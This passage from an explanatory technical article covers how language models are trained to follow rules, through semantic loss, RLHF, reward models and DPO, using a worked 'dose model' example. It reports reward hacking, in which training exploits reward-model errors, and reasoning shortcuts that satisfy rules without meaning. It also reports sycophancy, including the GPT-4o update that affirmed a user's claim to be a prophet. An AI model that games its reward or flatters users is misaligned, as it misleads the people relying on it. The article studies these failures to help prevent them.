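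The reanalysis is therefore evidence against only one training procedure on one task. The film reviews already included correct labels for several hundred "A but B" sentences, so the teacher may have added little. In Ganchev and colleagues' earlier work on word alignment, training with the constraint gave better results than applying it only when the model was used. The reanalysis does show that a developer can't assume a network has learned a rule because the rule was in the training objective. To find out, the developer has to test the network without applying the rule, on inputs the rule covers, and with enough random seeds to separate the effect from chance.

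The rule was also sometimes wrong. Krishna and colleagues asked nine people to rate each "A but B" test sentence. When they kept only the sentences on which the raters agreed most strongly, applying the rule at test time lowered average accuracy.

### The probability of satisfying a rule

In 2018 Jingyi Xu and four colleagues proposed a loss that avoids soft truth values. A rule divides the possible outputs into those that satisfy it and those that break it, so the network's probabilities determine how likely it is to satisfy the rule. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, write it for a network with $n$ yes-or-no outputs that are independent of one another once the input is known:

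$$L_{\text{SL}} = -\log \sum_{y \,\models\, K}\; \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $K$ is the rule, and $y \models K$ means the output $y$ satisfies it. The developer adds $\lambda L_{\text{SL}}$ to the usual training loss, as with any other regularizer.

For the dose model, the sum runs over the three kinds of reply. An answer with a caution satisfies "if it answers, it cautions". A refusal also satisfies it, because the rule applies only to replies that answer. The probability of satisfying the rule is therefore $0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6$, and the semantic loss is $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$.

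The semantic loss is also the KL divergence between the current model and the closest distribution that never breaks the rule. The developer would get that distribution by deleting every answer without a caution and rescaling the rest, which would leave 83.3% cautious answers and 16.7% refusals. Its divergence from the current model is exactly $-\ln 0.6$.

Assuming independence can change the result. Suppose the network had one output for "answers", at 0.9, and another for "cautions", at 0.5. Treating them as independent would give a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.6, because the formula would give some weight to refusals that contain a caution, which are not among the three kinds of reply. The number of combinations is also a problem, since 20 yes-or-no outputs have more than a million. Bortolotti and colleagues first compile each rule into a compact circuit that computes the sum without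 listing every combination.

A model that refuses every question has a semantic loss of zero, just like one that adds a caution to every answer. The developer could penalise refusals by also requiring the model to answer. Only a cautious answer would then satisfy the rules, and the semantic loss would be $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$, the same as the ordinary loss on a recorded cautious answer. But the model would then have to answer even questions it ought to refuse.

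### Examples as very strict rules

This equality holds more generally. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* that the usual training loss for language models is the semantic loss of the rule that every token must match the recorded one. For the three-token reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, both losses are $-\ln 0.36 \approx 1.02$.

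Richardson and colleagues measure how demanding a rule is by how rarely random guessing would satisfy it. Random guessing would satisfy "If A, then B" 75% of the time, because the rule is true in three of the four combinations of A and B. The rule therefore carries 0.415 bits of information. A recorded text of $n$ tokens allows only one of $2^n$ combinations and carries $n$ bits. A conditional rule may therefore give a much weaker training signal than an example, although it can cover far more inputs.

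The same team tested whether language models trained in the ordinary way follow such rules. One rule was that if "a golden retriever is a dog" is a plausible continuation, "a golden retriever is a mammal" should be plausible too. Google's 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model did better than random guessing on 79.7% of the examples, but the 12-billion-parameter version did so on only 45.2%. The larger models tended to give the specific fact a higher probability than the general one. Richardson and colleagues caution that this doesn't make them worse reasoners overall. They used the rules only for testing, so it remains open whether training on them would help.

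### What the semantic loss added in 2026 tests

Bortolotti and colleagues trained networks with and without the semantic loss on 18 tasks, from adding handwritten digits to recognizing traffic situations. The rules came from experts or from language models given a description of the task. When the rules were correct, the average F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) changed by between 0 and 0.02. The gains were largest on tasks whose rules excluded most outputs. On sudoku, the score rose from 0.74 to between 0.85 and 0.89.

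Compliance improved more than accuracy. In a sushi-ranking task, only 6% of the ordinary network's outputs satisfied the rules. With the semantic loss and the experts' formula, 88% did, but the F1 score rose only from 0.16 to 0.18. The network had learned to produce valid rankings, but most of them were still wrong. On sudoku, the experts' formula raised compliance only from 11% to 23%. A developer who needs complete compliance has to enforce the rule on the outputs. Bortolotti and colleagues did this in a parallel set of tests, using a final layer that gives every forbidden output a probability of zero.

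Writing the rules has become less of an obstacle. Given a detailed description of each task, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 of these formulas allowed exactly the same outputs as the experts' formulas. Overly strict formulas did more harm than overly loose ones. A smaller model wrote a formula that allowed only 2% of the valid outputs, and training on it reduced the share of outputs that satisfied the correct rule by 23 percentage points.

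*On Semantic Loss Fine-Tuning Approach for Preventing Model Collapse in Causal Reasoning* (Deshmukh and Gupta, 2026) appears to show a much larger benefit in a language model. Deshmukh and Gupta fine-tuned the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 on questions such as whether one event leads to another through a chain of causes. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered "Yes" to every test question and was right 27.7% of the time. With a semantic loss, its answers varied and 70.4% were right.

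There are two reasons to doubt that the rule was responsible. First, the original model had already scored 70.1%, so fine-tuning with the semantic loss had mostly avoided damage. Second, by the paper's formulas, the added term is the negative logarithm of the probability of "Yes" when the chain exists and of "No" when it doesn't. Those are also the correct labels, so the term repeats the ordinary loss, with a weight that rises from 0.05 to 0.30, and adds no information. On a further test of 1,000 questions designed to expose shallow guessing, the model that always said "Yes" scored 70.8%, and the model trained with the semantic loss scored 69.8%.

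### Satisfying a rule by avoiding its condition

The dose model can satisfy its rule by refusing, and networks do find solutions like this in practice. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, but replaced the label on every 6 with a rule that if an image turned upside down is a 9, the original image is a 6. A network that could recognize a 9 should have been able to use this rule to learn to recognize a 6.

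The network trained with the semantic loss never classified an upside-down 6 as a 9, so the rule never applied and was perfectly satisfied. The network recognized none of the sixes, and its accuracy over all digits was 76.1%, compared with 88.4% for a network trained without the rule. Four other established methods for combining networks with logic recognized between 0% and 7.8% of the sixes.

Separate counts of how often the network avoided the condition and how often it reached the intended conclusion revealed the problem, which the 100% compliance rate did not show. For the dose model, the equivalent is to report the rate of refusals alongside the rate of missing cautions.

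DeepStochLog, an existing method, recognized 97.7% of the sixes, and Takemura and Inoue's proposed method recognized 92.3%. Their method represents the rules as a matrix in which each entry stands for one definite statement, such as "this image is a 6". They argue that this pushes the network to settle on one digit instead of spreading its probability over all the digits except 9. On a second collection of handwritten digits, their method recognized only 42.4% of the sixes. When 9 was the missing digit, it recognized 65.6% in the first collection and 19.4% in the second.

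### Right answers from wrong concepts

A network can also reach the intended conclusions while misidentifying the concepts in the rule. In many systems that combine networks with logic, the network first recognizes concepts in the input, such as digits in images, and rules then turn those concepts into an answer, such as a sum. The training data usually label only the answers.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give a small example. A network sees images of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, but only in two pairs: 0 with 3, and 1 with 2. The rule for each pair is that the digits add up to 3. Two of the ways to satisfy both rules are:

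| Image | Intended reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both readings fit every training example, as do six others that give each image a different digit. More examples of the same pairs would not rule any of them out. But when the network with the swapped reading is later given two images of a 1 to add, it outputs 4.

Such a solution is a reasoning shortcut, which satisfies the stated rules with concepts that don't mean what was intended. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a more dangerous case. A self-driving car has to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights makes the right decision every time. If engineers reuse its concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will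 drive on when there are people in the road. A dose model that added a warning whenever the patient was pregnant or took other medicines could confuse those two conditions in the same way, and nobody would notice until a new rule treated them differently.

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four things: the rules, the combinations of concepts in the data, the training objective and the design of the network. Even data that covers every combination may not prevent them. Suppose a network has to recognize three yes-or-no concepts, and the only label says whether the number of "yes" values is odd or even. Four of the eight combinations are odd and four are even. The network can mistake any combination for another in the same group and still get the label right. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, count $4^4 \times 4^4 = 65{,}536$ ways to get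 every label right, only one of which uses the intended concepts.

### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to require the network to reconstruct its input from the concepts, so that it can't use one concept for two different things. In the odd-and-even example, this reduces the number of solutions to $4! \times 4! = 576$, because the network can still swap concepts as long as it keeps them distinct. Labelling the concepts directly is more powerful but takes more work. According to the formulas in the same paper, a developer who also used reconstruction would have to label six of the eight combinations to leave only the intended solution.

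The design of the network can do a great deal to prevent shortcuts when the concepts are naturally separate. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained networks to add two handwritten digits, using every possible pair. Of the networks that added almost perfectly, 83% to 100% had learned a shortcut, depending on the method. When the researchers made each network read the two images separately with the same parameters, none learned a shortcut.

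That was no longer enough when the training data left out most of the pairs. With 16 of the 100 pairs, networks trained with the semantic loss had an F1 score of 99.3% for the sums and 0.2% for the digits. Adding reconstruction, labels for some digits and a penalty for overusing a few concepts raised the digit score to 47.2%, compared with over 96% for two other methods. In another test, all three methods learned the digits almost perfectly when they had to predict both the sum and the product. This remedy requires a second task that uses the same concepts and rules out the wrong readings.

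Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained a network on real driving scenes to choose actions such as stopping or turning left, using a method that guarantees compliance with the rules. The network's F1 score was 71.4% for the actions but only 39.4% for the 21 concepts behind them. Adding labels for the concepts raised the concept score to 60.5% but lowered the action score to 68.2%.

A developer can also look for shortcuts before training. Takemura and colleagues wrote a program that lists every reading that satisfies a set of rules, assuming that each concept has exactly one meaning. They prove that if swapping two concepts leaves all the rules satisfied, a shortcut exists. But a shortcut can also exist without such a swap. For example, if the rules require each of three digits to be one more than the digit before, with 0 following 2, every swap breaks a rule, but 0, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 0 and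 2, 0, 1 all satisfy them. Deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete in general, so no known method does it quickly for every large set of rules.

When the program finds shortcuts, a few labels may remove them. In the example with four digits, labelling the image of the 0 reduces the eight readings to two, and labelling the image of the 1 leaves only the intended reading. In unfavourable cases, the developer has to label every concept that the possible readings disagree on. The program also needs explicit rules and a list of the concepts, which a developer rarely has for a chatbot's conversations.

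Even rules that allow only one reading don't guarantee that training will find it. Takemura and Inoue trained networks on the digits 0 to 4, using only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. These sums leave three possible readings if the network may give two images the same digit. Adding 0 + 2 leaves only one, but a network trained on all five sums with the semantic loss still recognized only 19.1% of the digits, about the same as random guessing. Two more sums raised this to 27.1%, while the matrix method reached 99.5% and an older method, NeurASP, reached 99.3%. NeurASP had recognized none of the sixes in the earlier test, so avoiding one kind of shortcut didn't ensure avoiding the other.

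## Learning from people's comparisons

Unlike a target rate or a logical rule, preference data don't require a definition of a caution that a program can apply. They record which of two outputs a person, or a model standing in for one, judged better, and people can often tell which reply is better without being able to say why. Lambert adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. However, the developer no longer sets the rate of missing cautions, which depends partly on the model's initial behaviour and on a penalty meant mainly to stop the model from drifting.

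### From instructions to a reward model

The usual procedure follows the one behind InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, gave them detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, with a ranking of nine outputs yielding 36 comparisons.

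Labellers needed instructions on which qualities to prioritise when they conflicted. The researchers prioritised helpfulness to the user while collecting training data, but told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Labellers could therefore prefer a helpful reply to a harmful request during training data collection but rank the same reply lower in the final evaluation.

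Even with shared instructions, the labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so a preference is best treated as a probability. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each reply a score $r$ and derives the probability from the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

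Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that a labeller prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. A reward model is a scoring function learned from preference data. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, and training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If $y_w$ is the reply that won a comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost, the loss is

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

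Suppose labellers prefer the dose model's cautious answer to the answer without a caution 75% of the time, and to a refusal 90% of the time. These rates are odds of three to one and nine to one, which correspond to score differences of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$. If the cautious answer scores 0, the answer without a caution scores −1.10 and the refusal scores −2.20.

Adding 100 to all three scores would not change the formula's result, because it uses only the differences between them. A score therefore doesn't show whether a reply is acceptable. Similarly, Lambert notes that the chosen reply in the data is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. For example, if both replies state a dangerous dose, the labeller still picks one.

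The scores also imply that labellers prefer an answer without a caution to a refusal 75% of the time. Real labellers might well prefer the refusal. No set of three scores could then reproduce all their percentages, and the reward model's scores would be a compromise between them.

### Training against the reward model

The next step trains the language model to produce replies that score well, while keeping it near the reference model, which is the model before preference training. Writing $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, the objective is

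$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to where it started. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model to the kinds of reply that the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

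Developers approach the maximum by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of those that did better than expected. The exact maximum has a simple formula. The short proof by Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, takes the same steps as the derivation of the projection, again with a multiplier $\gamma$ for the sum of the probabilities:

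$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\pi(y \mid x) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \beta - \gamma = 0$$

Rearranging gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The formula has the same shape as projection onto an expectation constraint, with $r/\beta$ in place of $-\lambda\phi$. Real training runs only approximate it.

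### The dose model after preference training

With $\beta = 1$, the three probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 are multiplied by 1, 1/3 and 1/9. Dividing the results by their sum, 0.644, gives 0.776, 0.207 and 0.017. Other values of $\beta$ give other models from the same comparisons:

| $\beta$ | With caution | Without caution | Refusal | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0 |
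| 2 | 0.654 | 0.302 | 0.044 | 0.055 |
| 1 | 0.776 | 0.207 | 0.017 | 0.174 |
| 0.56 | 0.897 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.373 |

At $\beta = 1$ the model leaves out the caution in 20.7% of replies, more than twice the 10% limit. It meets the limit only once $\beta$ falls to about 0.56. As $\beta$ goes from very large values towards zero, the rate passes through every value between 40% and 0%. The comparisons are compatible with all of these rates because they record which reply is better, and by what odds, but no target rate.

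The result also depends on the reference model. If the reference model gave 30% cautious answers, 60% answers without a caution and 10% refusals, training with the same reward model and $\beta = 1$ would still produce 39% answers without a caution.

A developer could lower $\beta$ step by step until the rate reached 10%. But the developer would have to count cautions, which requires the definition of a caution that comparisons seemed to make unnecessary. Lowering $\beta$ also gives more weight to every other preference in the reward model, including the one against refusals, so refusals almost disappear.

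### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, reaches the same solution without fitting a separate reward model. They solve the formula for the score instead of the probability:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is the obstacle, because computing it means summing over all possible replies. But it is the same for every reply to a given question, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so it cancels. What remains for each reply is a score $s_\theta(x,y)$, equal to $\beta$ times the logarithm of a ratio: the reply's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. Putting this score into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

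$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Both routes give the same result for the dose model. With $\beta = 1$, training raised the probability of the cautious answer from 0.5 to 0.776, a log ratio of 0.44, and lowered the probability of the answer without a caution from 0.4 to 0.207, a log ratio of −0.66. The difference is 1.10, or $\ln 3$, which is the score difference that predicts a 75% preference. A model with these probabilities fits the comparisons exactly, so DPO would not change it further, and it would still not meet the 10% limit unless the developer lowered $\beta$.

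DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, without needing new replies from the model. Each update makes the preferred reply more likely and the other less likely, with more weight on pairs that the model ranks wrongly. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO on summarizing and on single replies to users.

### Habits that fill gaps in the instructions

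When the instructions don't cover a case, labellers have to use their own judgement and may share a blind spot. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which labellers ranked replies to people who had written about self-harm. Some favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. A reward model trained on those choices would have no basis for distinguishing between offering help and giving that US number.

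The usual quality checks are poor at catching this. A developer who measures how often labellers agree will see high agreement if they all have the same habit. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) extends the worry from shared backgrounds to shared working conditions. It argues that these conditions can push many labellers' judgements in the same direction, so discarding the labellers who disagree with the rest doesn't help.

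Testing on new labellers is a stronger check, but only if they differ in the relevant way. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. The small gap suggests that the models did not rely heavily on individual labellers' quirks, but the test would not have revealed a habit common to all five groups, such as preferring replies that give an American telephone number. That habit would be easy to notice in the trained model's replies to users in other countries.

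### Errors that training exploits

A reward model can predict labellers' choices well on ordinary replies and still be badly wrong about rare ones. Training then favours the rare replies that the reward model overrates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs. Two are common and have true acceptability scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and the reward model ranks them correctly. The third has a probability of 2% and an acceptability of 0.4, but it earns the highest reward because of an irrelevant feature, and strong optimization shifts the model being trained towards it.

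The same thing can happen to the dose model. Suppose 1% of its replies apologize at length and give no dose, and the reward model wrongly predicts that labellers would prefer these replies to a cautious answer 95% of the time. Training with $\beta = 1$ would raise their share to 23%, and training with $\beta = 0.56$, the value that met the limit, would raise it to 78%. The rate of answers without a caution would still look excellent, at about 2%.

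*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. The language model produced more and more apologies, and the training collapsed.

The classic measurements of this effect, known as reward over-optimization, come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for an experiment of that size, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the labellers. It judged 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. As they optimized replies against a smaller model, that model's score kept rising, while the score from the large one rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed the curve

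$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. The curve peaks at $\log d = a/b - 1$, so a smaller $b$ lets training go further before it does harm. Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance.

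DPO can also be overoptimized, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fitted DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judged the replies.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the developer allows, the largest achievable improvement grows roughly as

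$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The proof assumes that the quality of replies follows a bell curve. If the KL divergence $K$ is below about $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, the developer misses possible improvement. Above that level, further optimization risks exploiting errors. More data therefore helps only a little. Squaring the number of comparisons, say from 600 to 360,000, raises the ceiling on improvement by about 41%, and doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more KL divergence.

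Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ using 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. When the labels contained no noise, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the best scores. But for the smallest reward models, a curve in $\log M$ fitted about as well as one in $\sqrt{M}$. The researchers selected or reweighted existing replies instead of training a language model, so their results are better evidence about the limits of a reward model than about any particular training run.

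Replacing the learned score with a written rubric doesn't remove the effect either. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model was trained on medical questions with rewards from such rubrics. Its score on a more trusted measure peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps, then declined while the reward kept rising to 72%.

A rising reward is therefore weak evidence of improvement, and developers need a separate measure to see the peak. In severe cases they can see the damage in the text. Lambert lists repeated passages, sudden changes of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer.

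### Approval in place of accuracy

Even when the reward model is right about what people prefer, the preference itself can be the problem. The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which affirmed a user's claim to be a prophet. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings judge one reply at a time instead of comparing two, but they also reward whatever people approve of. OpenAI believed that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable replies, and that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

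OpenAI's automatic evaluations had found no problems, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Their approval was unlikely to reveal sycophancy, though, because sycophancy pleases users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. It completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing the model on April 28. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account separates the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes, so the ratings' exact contribution is unknown.

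Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model more sycophantic. For a question that contains a false belief, they divide the reference model's replies into those that agree with the belief and those that don't. Agreement increases exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among the agreeing replies. A few agreeing replies with very high scores can therefore increase agreement, even if corrections score better on average.

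Suppose the dose model wrongly agrees 20% of the time when a user says that doubling the dose is safe. If labellers prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons, training with $\beta = 1$ raises the rate to 27%, and with $\beta = 0.56$ to 34%. A starting rate of 1% would rise only to about 1.5% or 2%, respectively, so a mild bias does most harm where the model was already unsure.

As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop agreement from rising above its starting rate. They derive the penalty by finding the distribution that meets this limit and is closest to the ordinary result. They thus use a written constraint to repair the learned reward.

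### What the remedies cost

A developer can address the hotline problem with more detailed instructions, telling labellers to check that a telephone number suits the user's country. New instructions don't change the choices already collected, though, and Mu and colleagues note that fixing the data often means relabelling it or collecting more, which is slow and expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, as small, and expects buyers to throw out much of the early data. Instructions will also miss some biases because the developer wouldn't think to mention them. Labellers may favour longer replies, or replies that open well, without noticing.

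Fresh comparisons address errors in the reward model more directly. If the dose model starts to apologize, labellers can judge the apologies, and the next reward model will score them lower. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses the language model's search for high scores to find replies that the reward model gets wrong, then trains the reward model on them. Lambert likewise recommends collecting comparisons on replies from the current model or a closely related one. However, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work in which repeated retraining on new feedback slowed over-optimization but brought smaller gains each round.

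A larger $\beta$ needs no new data, but it may do no more than stop training early. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the large model's score depended only on how far the language model had moved from its starting point, whatever penalty they used, although they warned that this result could be sensitive to their settings. Keeping that distance small can also help a model retain its earlier abilities. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the KL divergence from the original model closely predicted how much of its earlier ability a model lost during training.

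The penalty holds back good changes along with bad ones. With $\beta = 2$, the worthless apologies in the dose example would stay at about 5% of replies, but 29% would still be answers without a caution. The penalty especially limits good replies that the reference model rarely gives. If labellers would choose a certain reply over any other nine times out of ten, but the reference model produces it once in a thousand attempts, training with $\beta = 1$ raises its share to only 0.9%.

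*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) loosened this restriction by measuring the distance partly from the reference model and partly from the current, already improved one. Replies from standard PPO beat the reference model's in 80.9% of comparisons, and replies from the paper's two variants did so in 88.4% and 90.4%. A language model judged these comparisons, so the extra freedom may also have let the trained model exploit some of the judge's preferences that people don't share.

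Even the stated value of $\beta$ may not show how strongly the penalty affects training. Developers estimate the KL divergence from samples, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of building the estimate into training. In one, the penalty's effect on the parameters averages to zero, so in theory the model trains as if there were no penalty, whatever the value of $\beta$. In practice, that version made training unstable, and another made it collapse. The main tests used mathematics problems with checkable answers instead of human preferences, but the objective has the same penalty term in both cases.

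## How far the two methods are the same calculation

The ideal solutions of projection and of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty have the same form:

$$q(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}, \qquad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The terms match as follows:

| Projection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Current model $p$ | Reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
| Feature with its sign reversed, $-\phi$ | Score $r$ |
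| Multiplier $\lambda$ | $1/\beta$ |
| Limit $b$ | No counterpart |

A developer could therefore bring the dose model to its 10% limit by reinforcement learning without collecting human feedback. The score would be −1 for an answer without a caution and 0 for anything else, with $\beta = 1/\ln 6 \approx 0.56$. The ideal result is the same as the projection, with refusals at 15%. By coincidence, about the same $\beta$ brought the model trained on people's comparisons to 10%, but that model refused only 0.3% of the time. The calculation was the same in both cases. The refusal rates differ because the labellers' scores penalized refusals and the written score doesn't.

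Constraints can also reproduce the result of training on comparisons. After training on comparisons with $\beta = 1$, 20.7% of answers lacked a caution and 1.7% were refusals. Projecting the reference model onto limits of 20.7% and 1.7% gives the same distribution, with multipliers of $\ln 3$ and $\ln 9$. These limits follow from the labellers' preferences, the reference model and $\beta$, rather than being chosen by anyone.

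RLHF usually keeps its reference model fixed, while posterior regularization projects the current model again in every round. Repeating the projection does no harm if the developer solves for $\lambda$ each time, because $\lambda$ falls to zero once the model meets the limit. If the developer instead fixes $\lambda$ at $\ln 6$, a second round would cut the dose model's rate of missing cautions from 10% to 1.8%, unless labelled examples raised it again.

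### Learning part of the constraint

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Generative Models with Learnable Knowledge Constraints*, established this correspondence between posterior regularization and reinforcement learning that penalizes large changes to a model. They set the weight on the constraint by hand instead of solving for it. They wanted to borrow from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. If a constraint plays the same role as a reward, a program can learn it the same way. Training alternates between updating the model and adjusting the constraint to score real examples higher and samples from the corrected distribution $q$ lower.

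In their main experiment, a program received a photograph of a person and had to produce a picture of the same person in a different pose. The constraint required each part of the body to match the true picture. To check this, the researchers used a second network that labelled every pixel as head, leg and so on. They trained this network on other images beforehand, then either froze it or let it keep learning alongside the picture generator:

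| Training | Structural similarity to the true picture (1 = identical) | Share of cases ranked best by people |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.676 | 3% |
| Fixed constraint | 0.679 | 12% |
| Learned constraint | 0.727 | 77% |

The rankings cover 200 test cases, and ties counted for none of the three versions. Both constrained versions used the same rule about body parts, so the gain came from adapting the network that checked it. Hu and colleagues suspect that the frozen network did poorly partly because its original training images didn't fit the new task.

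The constraint has to be learned from real examples, however. In a second test, on filling gaps in sentences, the researchers tried fitting the constraint to the model's own output. This raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, from 30.30 to 31.27, while learning the constraint from real sentences lowered it to 28.69.

A scoring function can be partly written and partly learned. A developer could write a rule that answers about drug doses need a caution, then train a network on pharmacists' replies to recognise one. An outsider could read the rule but not the criteria the network learned.

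### Solving for the weight

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, describe $\beta$ as a setting "without a clear meaning". Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that it has one when the reward is simply pass or fail. The developer can then choose the share of replies that should pass and calculate $\beta$ from it. If the reference model passes with probability $A$ and the target is $\mu$, the formula for the ideal solution gives

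$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \log\frac{\mu\,(1-A)}{(1-\mu)\,A}$$

The dose model passes 60% of the time and the target is 90%, so $1/\beta = \ln 6$, the same as the multiplier in the projection.

A single $\beta$ can reproduce several limits at once only if the scores account for the limits' different multipliers. Separate limits for common and rare medicines needed multipliers of 1.35 and 3.58. To get the same result by reinforcement learning with $\beta = 1$, the developer would first have to solve for those numbers, then score a missing caution at −1.35 for a common medicine and −3.58 for a rare one.

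### Target rates for language models

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, applied expectation constraints directly to the 117-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. They had fine-tuned it on Wikipedia biographies, and 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women, against their target of 50%.

To find the multiplier, they sampled texts from the original model, weighted each one by the exponential factor, and adjusted the multiplier until the weighted share was close to the target. Reaching 50% exactly would require each biography of a woman to count about 12.5 times as much as any other. They then trained the model to imitate the weighted distribution.

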